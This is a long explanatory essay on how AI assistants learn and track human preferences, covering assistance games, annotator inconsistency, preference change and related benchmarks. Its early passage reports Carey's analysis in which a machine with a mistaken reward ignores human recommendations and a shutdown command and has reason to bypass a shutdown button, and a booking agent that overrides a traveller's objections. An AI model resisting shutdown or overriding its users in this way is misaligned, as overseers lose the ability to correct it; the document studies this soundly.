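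Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to write down.

Earlier results support part of Yudkowsky's answer. Behaviour can leave several reward functions equally likely however long a machine watches, so it may still be unsure when further observation can't help. These results don't show that the average would be disastrous, but they make it difficult to rely on Russell's 99.9%, because a goal that looks almost right can turn out badly when a machine pursues it hard, as in the example of the four goods. Much therefore depends on whether the machine's hypotheses include the truth.

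### When the model contains a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In one game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it gains 2 or loses 50. The person knows θ, and the machine is trying to learn it. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

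The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so it takes the risk whatever the person recommends, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. Learning more about θ can't help, because the mistake is in the formula that uses θ. In 5% of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The person loses 50 in those games, which lowers their average by 2.5. They can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average however well they play.

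If the machine instead has a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, the person can recommend the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can bypass the button still has a reason to do so. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working machine would then shut itself down too and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches the machine's expected loss from shutting down, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button brings the problem back.

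Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the machine having the right reward function and starting probabilities. It would be safer for the button to depend on one small module that engineers can verify separately. Engineers could still use an assistance game for everyday help, but a verified button doesn't protect against a machine that can avoid it.

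Mistakes about the person also matter. A machine that underestimates how reliable someone is will override them too often. Some evidence suggests that assistants can still help when their models of people are imperfect. In Minecraft, assistants trained with one simulated person usually helped other simulated people too. But these simulated people differed mainly in how they built, and none wanted anything that the assistant's model couldn't represent.

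### A goal that stays the same

The game assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that θ never changes, so it cannot represent people who are still discovering what they like or who change their minds. These assumptions can also weaken the machine's reason to defer to the person.

Suppose that after months of bookings, an agent is 99% sure that a traveller wants the cheap flight from JFK, and it assumes they answer wrongly 20% of the time. If a right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, booking without asking has an expected value of 9.8, compared with 7.9 for deferring to the traveller. So the agent doesn't ask, even though the traveller has recently come to care more about a short ride to the airport.

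If the traveller objects anyway, the agent treats this as a probable slip and is still 96% sure that they want the JFK flight. If the agent treats each further objection as independent evidence, it takes four before it considers the JFK flight more likely wrong than right. Because it assumes θ can't have changed, it then wrongly infers that the traveller probably never wanted the cheap flights and that the months of contented bookings were misleading.

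A designer could let θ describe a sequence of preferences, such as cheap flights this year and short rides the next. The rewards could then change over time within the rules of the game. But the person must know θ from the start, so the traveller would have to know on the first day what they would want a year later.

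## When a changed answer is a changed preference

Suppose a booking agent allows for its user's preferences changing. In March it asks a traveller whether they would rather fly from JFK or LaGuardia, and they say JFK. In June it asks again, and they say LaGuardia. If the agent treats every new answer as a new preference, it will follow slips and passing moods, but if it dismisses them all as slips, it will keep booking flights the traveller no longer wants.

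A preference change is a difference over time in what a person prefers, as distinct from noise in their answers or new information about the options. At least six explanations fit the traveller's two answers, and only the one at the bottom of this table is a preference change:

| Explanation | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | The traveller didn't care and named an airport to get on with the booking | Over many repeats of the question, they name each airport about equally often, however long the gap |
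| Constructed preference | They put an answer together from whatever the question brought to mind | They say JFK when the question mentions price and LaGuardia when it mentions the taxi ride, and do so reliably |
| Faulty question | They took "better" to mean cheaper in March and more pleasant in June | Their answers agree once the question is clear |
| New beliefs | They heard that the train to JFK had stopped running | They go back to JFK when the train does |
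| Discovery | They had never used LaGuardia, tried it, and liked it | The switch follows their first few trips from an unfamiliar airport, and then they settle |
| Real change | They have come to care more about a short ride | The new answer lasts, survives rewording, and holds for airports they already knew well |

The explanations can combine. A traveller who tries LaGuardia may find out that the queues are short and, after a few trips, come to care more about short queues. An agent that has only the two answers can't tell which explanations apply. It needs repeated questions, varied wording, or some knowledge of what happened between them.

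### Answers with no opinion behind them

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one year was a poor predictor of their answer in another, and it predicted about as well over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart with time. For one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, Converse found that the answers fit a simple model in which some people held a fixed view and everyone else guessed each time. Researchers call these guesses non-attitudes.

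Critics replied that people with stable views would produce the same pattern if the questions were vague, because errors caused by vagueness don't grow with time either. So the timing of switches helps separate noise from real change, but it doesn't show whether the noise comes from guessing or from vague questions.

People who judge AI systems also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

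A 68% match can arise in more than one way. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their favourite from each pair 80% of the time would match their earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Someone who had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would also match 68% of the time, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. More repeats would help distinguish the two. Over ten rounds, the first person would pick their favourite about eight times on every pair, while the second would pick it ten times on some pairs and split about evenly on the rest.

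Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs after a long gap with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But liking an answer, unlike judging similarity, depends on what the reader wants as well as on the text.

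Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors, and one as a real view that hadn't yet settled.

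These proportions are weaker evidence than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because the scores differed, so the 44 don't show how common contradictions are. They then sorted the cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about them, without a further test to rule out the other explanations.

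### Preferences made by the question

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so it depends on how the question is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 paper that people often have no complete ranking to consult, so they build an answer from the considerations that seem relevant at the time.

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet offers a good chance of a small win and the other a small chance of a large win. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts. These people aren't guessing, since they may answer the same way each time a question is repeated. But an observer who wants to know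 which bet they prefer gets a different result from each method.

This matters for assistants because an interface always presents options in some way. If the booking agent lists flights by price in March and by door-to-door time in June, the traveller might switch airports even though they still care about the same things. The agent could check by listing flights by price again.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, to test the effect of wording. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic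 shutdowns.

One researcher decided which pairs of requests were equivalent, and readers may disagree. In another pair, one request asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other comes from someone studying penetration testing who wants "the detailed steps". A person who rates the second request as more harmful may just be reading carefully. The effect also varied between pairs, with large differences in 24% of cases for the reactor requests but only 5% for a pair about Goldman Sachs.

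Experienced annotators may be less sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators with strong track records scored answers under several versions of the same instructions. Their agreement across versions was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was probably an easier test, because only the instructions changed, not the answers.

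Repeating or rewording a question won't always reveal a flaw in it. An annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. If they take it to mean informative every time but the developer meant something else, their answers will be stable but won't address the developer's question. The developer has to ask annotators what they took the word to mean.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason for caution about asking the traveller why they changed their answer. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair and explained why. Four times per person, the page that asked for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected and told them it was their choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had rejected an answer about why people connect Lucifer with the planet Venus. The answer contained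 factual errors, but when the page presented it as their choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants who reported nothing still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly remembered it. The texts were also unfamiliar and mattered little to anyone, whereas a traveller would surely notice a ticket from the wrong airport. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a preference, but it doesn't show that people have no preferences.

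### New beliefs about the same options

People also change their answers because they learn something. If Alice orders a burger after her doctor gives her the all-clear, the assistant can test for this by asking whether she would still want the burger if her health problem came back. If she says no, she still prefers to stay healthy and only her beliefs have changed.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected second opinions of this kind outside the laboratory. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when they opened an email on a closely related subject, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. The study produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating for the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 of those. They changed their relevance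 rating even more often, but in both directions.

Their reasons were mostly about facts. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, and a colleague then pointed out that the policy no longer applied. The participant had wanted a correct answer all along but no longer believed they had got one. Another participant described a recipe that looked useful until they tried to cook it, though that conversation wasn't rated in the study.

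The study's 71 pairs come from only eight people, and trust was the only one of five measures whose change was statistically significant (p = 0.045). An email on the same subject doesn't prove that the person had acted on the chatbot's advice. Even so, the accounts suggest a common way for first ratings to be wrong without any change in preference. A developer who wants to know whether an answer was good has reason to collect the later rating too.

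### Discovering one's own taste

Someone can know all the facts about an option and still not know whether they will like it. In the earlier example of a viewer trying out film genres, the assistant could only watch. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) lets the assistant act as well. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about learning by trial and error, a player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to balance trying new ones against playing the best one so far.

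In the assistive version, Alice could be choosing lunch with an assistant that places the orders. Each day has three steps:

1. Alice asks for a meal, based on how much she enjoyed earlier ones.
2. The assistant sees her request and orders that meal or a different one.
3. Alice eats it and finds out how much she likes it. The assistant never sees this.

The aim is to keep regret low. Regret is the sum over all days of μ* − μ, where μ* is Alice's average enjoyment of her best meal and μ is her average enjoyment of the meal the assistant ordered.

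If Alice knows her own taste and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, the assistant can order whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the assistant keeps ordering for her.

The same rule can fail if Alice is still learning what she likes. Suppose salad always gives her 5 points of enjoyment, and curry gives 7 on average but varies. Her first curry gives her only 3, so she goes back to salad. The assistant counts her requests and soon orders salad every day. Alice gets no new evidence about curry, so she never asks for it again and loses an average of 2 points a day. Her requests are stable, but they don't reflect what she would like best.

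The assistant can avoid this by ordering the most requested meal on most days and occasionally ordering each of the others, less and less often but never stopping. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret per day then shrinks towards zero, provided Alice asks most often for the meal she has enjoyed most so far. However, she sometimes gets curry when she asked for salad.

Their most surprising result concerns someone who changes her answer all the time. Suppose Alice asks for a meal again if she liked it, and for something else at random if she didn't. On her own she would do badly, because she gives up good meals after one bad day. But the assistant can infer from each request exactly whether she liked the last meal, so it can do as well as the best possible learner that could see her enjoyment directly. An assistant that took each new request as a change in her taste would miss this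 information.

Alice's underlying taste never changes in this model, so any change in what she asks for must come from learning or noise. A real person's taste can change too, so the assistant would have to look at when she switches and between which options to tell whether she is still learning what she likes. Learning should produce the most switching early on and among unfamiliar options. If Alice has eaten curry every week for ten years, she is no longer learning whether she likes it.

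### When the person changes

Real changes also come in several forms. In drift, someone's preferences shift gradually without a decision, as when the traveller loses patience with long taxi rides. They may not notice until somebody asks. A person can also choose to change, for example by deciding to put family before saving money. A chosen change usually has a date, and it should show up at once in related decisions, such as which evenings they are willing to travel.

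The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about changes that people can't fully assess in advance. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Nobody can fully know what it will be like for them until they do it, and doing it may also change what they care about. An agent would therefore learn little by asking the traveller beforehand which airport they would prefer as a parent, however carefully it phrased the question.

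This can look like discovery, because in both cases a new answer follows an experience. The difference is whether the person would have enjoyed the same thing before. The traveller would have liked LaGuardia just as much a year earlier if they had simply never tried it, but not if parenthood changed them. An agent could look for evidence in how they rated something familiar. If they had used LaGuardia for years and complained about it, then began to praise it after the baby arrived although the airport was the same, their preference probably changed.

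Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Someone might take a class to learn to love opera and still fall asleep during a performance. Their playlists suggest, correctly, that they currently prefer pop. Unlike someone whose taste is merely drifting, they work at the change and treat dozing off as their own failure rather than as proof that opera is dull. An assistant that asked only what they like would miss this, so it would also have to ask what they are trying to like.

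Li and colleagues ran a 13-week study to find out how often events in people's lives coincide with changed preferences. They released it with HorizonBench in November 2026. The 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again.

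Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. The share of events that count depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 70% if a one-point move were enough and 7% if four points were required.

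The study can't show how much of this movement the events caused, because people's ratings also change for unrelated reasons. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for such reasons, between two and five of the six would do so for about 18% of events. The natural comparison is with planned events that fell through, but Li and colleagues left those out of their estimate. The participants had also chosen the six preferences as ones the event might affect. In addition, 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they weren't typical of people who use assistants.

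The data should still help separate the explanations. They include the status of cancelled and delayed events. Participants also kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so researchers can check whether a change lasted. Participants predicted their own future ratings too, which allows a test of projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's current tastes more than they will. Li and colleagues used the 17.5% figure mainly to set how often simulated users change in their benchmark.

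### Change and noise in the same people

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. People made 60 of these choices per session, in up to five sessions held up to three days apart. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

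The researchers measured two kinds of stability. Response stability is the share of times that a person gave their more common answer to a repeated scenario:

Response stability = times they chose the more common answer / times they saw the scenario

Someone who picked patient A on eight occasions out of ten would score 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5.

Model stability compares a person's apparent decision rule in different sessions. For each session, Keswani and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict that person's choices. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated:

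Model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 85% of pairs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, the score would be 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6–20% of the time. They changed it least often when nearly everything favoured one patient, and more often when the considerations were evenly balanced. The noisy-choice model predicts this pattern because it makes errors more likely when two options are close in reward. Agreement between a person's models also fell as the sessions got further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it is some evidence of real change, because guessing alone wouldn't make agreement fall over time.

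Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median of each measure:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable responses** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable responses** | 55 people | 153 people |

The table shows that the two kinds of instability usually go together. One likely reason is that each model learned from only 60 choices, so someone who answers carelessly will produce a different model each time even if their view of who should get a kidney never changes. The table doesn't show how many people are unstable in absolute terms, because the split at the median guarantees that about half of the participants count as unstable on each measure.

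The 55 people with unstable responses but stable models kept contradicting themselves on individual cases, yet they weighed the patients' characteristics in much the same way throughout. This looks more like noise around a fixed preference than a changed preference.

People with stable responses tended to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. Researchers will also need to check those reasons, because Wu's participants readily justified choices they hadn't made.

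Instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on a single person's choices had an error rate that was on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everybody's choices, the difference was 5 points, though it made more errors than the single-person models for all four groups.

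The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of the four cases, errors for people who were unstable on both measures rose significantly as the training data got older. Noise alone would make a person equally hard to predict in every later session, so the rise again suggests that some of these people were changing, even within two weeks.

### Is there a preference to learn?

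Findings like these have led some researchers to suspect that on many questions people have no preference for a machine to learn. The argument goes as follows:

1. Learning from comparisons treats each answer as a report of a preference that the person already had.
2. Someone who already had a preference would give the same answer when asked again, or in other words, unless the preference had changed in the meantime.
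3. On contested or unfamiliar questions, people often give different answers.
4. Many of these differences appear within days, or between two wordings of one question, when nothing has happened that would change what a person wants.
5. So on such questions, many people had no preference until somebody asked.
6. A model trained on their answers learns from the wording, the order and the mood of the moment, and collecting more answers in the same way won't fix that.

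The third premise holds for some questions far more than for others. Kidney allocation is among the most contested questions, yet people still repeated their answers at least 80% of the time on average.

The second premise is more vulnerable, because it leaves no room for weak preferences. Suppose someone picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. But they still lean towards A, and a system that gives them A will please them more often than one that gives them B. The noisy-choice model treats this 75% tendency as a usable preference, equivalent to a reward difference of about 1.1 when β is 1.

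Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, when a person gives weight to different but reasonable considerations on different days. But they point out that a 75% figure can also have other causes. Someone with no opinion who answers four times has a 5 in 16 (31%) chance of picking A at least three times. Someone who always picks the first answer will pick A 75% of the time if it comes first in three comparisons out of four, and 25% of the time if the developer reverses the order. The noisy-choice model would assign the same reward difference of 1.1 to anyone who picks A 75% of the time, whatever the reason.

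Developers can partly correct for this by shuffling the order and adding a term for position to the model. A more basic problem is that they usually have one answer per person per question, and a single click can't reveal a 75% tendency. A tendency is good evidence of a preference if it persists over many repeats and survives changes in order and wording. Without those checks, developers can't tell whether it reflects a preference or the way the question was presented.

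The fifth premise also establishes less than it may seem to. Even if the traveller had no view about airports until the agent asked, the agent can still learn from the answer, as long as the question brought up what matters to the traveller. Once they have thought about price and taxi rides, they may stick to their conclusion for years.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens if developers discard inconsistent annotators. In PluriHarms, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a request was harmful, and report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators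 flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

This shows that the choice of annotators can change what a model learns about harm. It is weaker evidence that the discarded annotators had no real opinions, because the measure doesn't use repeated questions. A theme like privacy includes both mild and alarming requests, and someone who distinguishes between them will give more varied ratings than someone who condemns them all. Verdicts also flipped on 11 prompts when the panels came only from the less consistent half, compared with 17 for the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether such filtering produces better reward models is still an open question.

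For a more direct check, they suggest giving annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. By their estimate, this adds 5–10% to the cost of a dataset and exposes people who answer at random. To detect constructed preferences as well, developers would need to vary the wording. A personal assistant gets some repeats without asking for them, since the traveller has to choose an airport for every trip. But those choices may be weeks or months apart, and the traveller's preferences may change in between.

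## Tracking a preference as it changes

Preference tracking means keeping an estimate of a person's preferences up to date as they change. If a preference never changes, old evidence about it is as good as new. If it can change, the traveller's choice of JFK in March is direct evidence only of what they preferred in March. It is weaker evidence of what they prefer in June, and the more likely their preference was to change in between, the weaker it is.

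### Estimating a hidden state that moves

In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues treat the user's current preferences as a hidden state. The assistant sees only the conversations, and a life event can change the state between them. With each new observation, a tracker based on this model first allows for the chance that the preference has changed since the last one, then updates its estimate using Bayes' rule.

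Suppose a traveller who has long preferred JFK mentions that they have had a baby. In the 13-week study, 17.5% of life events changed several related preferences, so the agent gives a 0.175 chance that the traveller now prefers LaGuardia. They later complain about a long taxi ride. The agent considers that remark four times as likely from someone who prefers LaGuardia as from someone who prefers JFK:

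P(changed | remark) = (0.175 × 4) / (0.175 × 4 + 0.825 × 1) = 0.46

A second complaint of the same strength raises the probability to 0.77. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the agent should keep booking JFK after one complaint and switch after two. After the first complaint the probability is close to 0.5, so asking the user would be especially useful then.

An agent that assumes fixed preferences starts with a probability of 0 that the traveller's preference has changed. Multiplying 0 by four still gives 0, so no number of remarks can raise that probability.

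An agent should also become less sure of a preference as time passes without new evidence. Suppose it is 99% sure which airport a traveller prefers and assumes a 2% chance each month that the preference switches. After six months without evidence, it should be only 88% sure. In the earlier booking example, asking was worthwhile below 90%, so this agent should ask again.

### How fast to forget

The calculation requires knowing how often people's preferences change and how each preference affects what they say. A cruder method avoids both requirements by giving each observation less weight as it ages. The designer only has to choose how quickly the weight falls.

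Suppose an agent multiplies the weight of every past answer by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives, and books whichever airport has more total weight. If a traveller with a long record of choosing JFK switches to LaGuardia, the agent switches too after seven trips. With a factor of 0.99 it takes 69 trips. With 0.7 it takes two, but two careless answers in a row will also change the booking. Someone who answers carelessly 20% of the time has a 4% chance of doing so on both answers in any given pair.

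*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies discounting to preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. Ordinary methods treat a changed preference as noise in the labels, so they learn the old preference, which most of the data reflects. The discounted version gives more weight to recent comparisons, even though there are fewer of them. It did better than the ordinary method when preferences had changed sharply and matched it when they hadn't changed.

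How quickly an assistant should discount old data depends on what it is predicting. *WASP* (2026) gave a language model one portion of a person's past writing and measured how well it predicted their later writing. The most recent portion worked best for both Amazon reviews and abstracts. Compared with using a stranger's writing, the oldest portion of a person's reviews still gave about half the advantage of the most recent portion. For abstracts, it gave only about 7%. The study measured writing rather than preferences, and an author's topics can change while their tastes stay the same. Even so, a single discount rate would probably be wrong for one of these two cases.

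Discounting old answers also works badly for preferences that come back. The test conversations in *CAPTURE* (2026) include abrupt changes, gradual changes that take three to five pieces of evidence to complete, and switches back and forth between two preferences. In another set of conversations, two preferences hold at once, each in a different setting. A traveller might want LaGuardia for work and JFK for family holidays, and an agent that forgets old answers would have to relearn the holiday preference every summer. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) therefore describes the task as deciding whether a new observation should revise the stored preference, leave it as it is, or go in a separate entry.

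Language models face the same trade-off without an explicit discount rate. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, on conversations of 10 to 50 sessions. Models that adapted readily to a user also went along with changes not based on new evidence, while the more resistant models missed genuine changes of mind.

### Six months of conversation

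HorizonBench tests whether a model notices a change in preference that the user never states. Li and colleagues' generator creates a simulated user with linked preferences, such as diet and choice of restaurant. It then invents life events, some of which change two to five of those preferences. Each event comes up in a short conversation that doesn't name any new preference. A history covers six months and about 4,300 turns. At the end, the model chooses which of five replies suits the user best.

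In one example, a restaurant owner recovering from a breakup tells the assistant that she likes stories and imagery. Later, her restaurant burns down, her community helps rebuild it, and she wins a heritage award. After these events, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence. The correct reply lists three steps to follow, while the outdated one tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall.

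Some questions would be easy to answer without the history because one reply looks better than the others. Li and colleagues therefore gave each question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. Five random guessers would all fail on about 33% of questions, but only 9.4% of the candidate questions passed this filter. The filter can also cause a model to score below the 20% expected from guessing. If models tend to choose the same reply, the filter removes the questions where that reply is correct and keeps those where it is wrong.

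The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below 20%. When the preference had changed and a model answered wrongly, it chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Every model exceeded that 25% baseline and was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

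Both effects are small, though. The average gap between changed and unchanged preferences was 2.7 percentage points, and models answered only 27.9% of the questions about unchanged preferences correctly, so most of the difficulty did not come from change. The excess of outdated replies came mainly from the histories generated by o3, where the outdated share was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the histories generated by two other models.

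A test on 200 questions gives clearer evidence that models fail to update. Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations from each history. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full six-month history, so the problem wasn't finding the relevant passages. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, scores rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

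Even after the user had told it about the change, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time, a second failure that still needs explaining.

### When the old preference is the better bet

A model that sticks to the old preference after a life event may be making a reasonable guess. Only 17.5% of events in the human study changed preferences by the researchers' definition, and those events changed an average of 2.6 of the six ratings. The chance that an event changes any single preference is therefore nearer 8%, leaving aside events that moved just one rating or all six, so the 17.5% used in the airport example was too high. In HorizonBench, 59% of the questions concern preferences that have changed, so a cautious model could do badly on the benchmark and still serve most real users well.

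Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer the changes. For 60 questions about changed preferences, three annotators read the user's profile, the earlier preference and what the user said about the event, then picked the new preference from five options, including the old one. The majority answer was the intended one for 86.7% of the questions. People can therefore usually infer the new preference from the event, at least when they are shown the relevant passage.

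But the annotators only saw cases in which something had changed, and being asked what the user was like after the event may have led them to expect a change. Someone who hears that a friend has become a chief executive could probably guess how her taste in advice would change if it did, but might still assume, correctly in most cases, that it hadn't changed.

Caution doesn't explain most of the original errors. A model that deliberately kept the old preference would choose the outdated reply nearly every time, but about 71% of the 25 models' wrong answers matched neither the old preference nor the new one. Caution explains the newer models' errors better. With the shortened histories, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply on 76 of the 200 questions and Gemini 4 Argon on 47, about half of each model's errors. Once the user stated the change, the models answered 33 of those 76 questions and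 27 of those 47 correctly, as we would expect if they had needed stronger evidence to drop the old preference.

To find out whether a model updates too slowly, researchers would also need to ask about life events that could plausibly have changed a preference but didn't, and count it as an error if the model assumes the preference changed. HorizonBench includes unchanged preferences, but its questions about them don't offer a wrong answer that such an event would make plausible. In actual use, an assistant could also ask the user, which the multiple-choice format doesn't allow.

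### Revising a request midway

People also change what they want within a single task, and they usually say so when they do. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that tests whether models follow these changes. It represents a request as a set of requirements. The user can add, withdraw or replace requirements, and the model should satisfy the set that remains at the end. For example, a user might ask for a program in one language and then switch to another, or impose a condition and then drop it. The benchmark includes a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade.

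Eight models attempted 125 tasks, including coding, maths, database queries and summaries. They fully completed 58–64% of the tasks when the final request came in a single message, and 18–26% when they had to work it out from a conversation with many revisions.

Long conversations are harder even without revisions, so Zhang and colleagues added a control with the same number of turns, in which the user gave the whole request at the start and afterwards only confirmed that nothing had changed. The control averaged 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the matching conversations with revisions, so length alone explains little of the loss. The control doesn't completely isolate the effect of revisions, because it also gives the model the whole request at once instead of piece by piece.

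In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) separately varied how many details users revealed one at a time, how many they revised, and how often they switched between related tasks. Accuracy on maths problems fell as each of these increased. With two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On a set of software problems, it fell only from 86% to 80%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

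Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the problem with a second model that maintains an explicit list of live requirements. After each message, it updates the list and removes anything the user has withdrawn. It also removes conclusions that depended on the withdrawn item. If a traveller raises their budget, for instance, the agent should also drop its earlier conclusion that only a hostel is affordable. The table shows average scores for one model, Qwen3.5-122B:

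| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |
| Conversation with revisions | 0.367 |
| The same, with older turns summarised | 0.354 |
| The same, with the list of live requirements | 0.467 |
| The same, with a perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |

Summarising didn't help, perhaps because a summary can preserve an old requirement alongside its replacement. The list recovered about a quarter of the loss. Even a perfect list, which stated exactly what the user wanted, recovered less than half. The old conversation was still in the model's context and may have continued to affect its answers.

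The list format itself may not have caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared it with simple recaps that used as many model calls and as much text, and couldn't establish a difference. Working out what the user still wants before starting to solve the task seems to help, whatever the format.

### What to keep in memory

An assistant that works with someone for months would use a lot of computation if it kept rereading everything they had said, so it needs a memory. The design of that memory affects which preferences the assistant retains.

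Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, compared designs on histories derived from over a million anonymised social-media actions, such as likes, saves and skips. Each of the 200 users is a composite of several real people with similar interests. Of 1,554 sustained interests, 77% kept recurring over the 30-day window, 13% faded, 8% were emerging, and about 1% were short bursts. An assistant that never forgot would therefore usually be right over a month. The difficult cases are interests that end, such as a cruise the user has finished planning.

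The researchers tested these cases by asking a question after a short-term interest had expired and checking whether the answer still relied on it. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest 25.7% of the time with textual memory, a short written profile that the model edits as it reads new activity. The rate was 51.4% with Mem0, a product that stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the question. Similarity search is good at finding that someone was planning a cruise, but it can't detect that the cruise is over. A model that edits a profile has a chance to delete the entry when it makes updates.

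The edited profile worked less well than the full history when users asked for help finding something they only vaguely remembered. On these questions, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8% with the full history and 6.2% with the profile. The profile used about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with over 400,000 for the full history, so it had to leave out most details.

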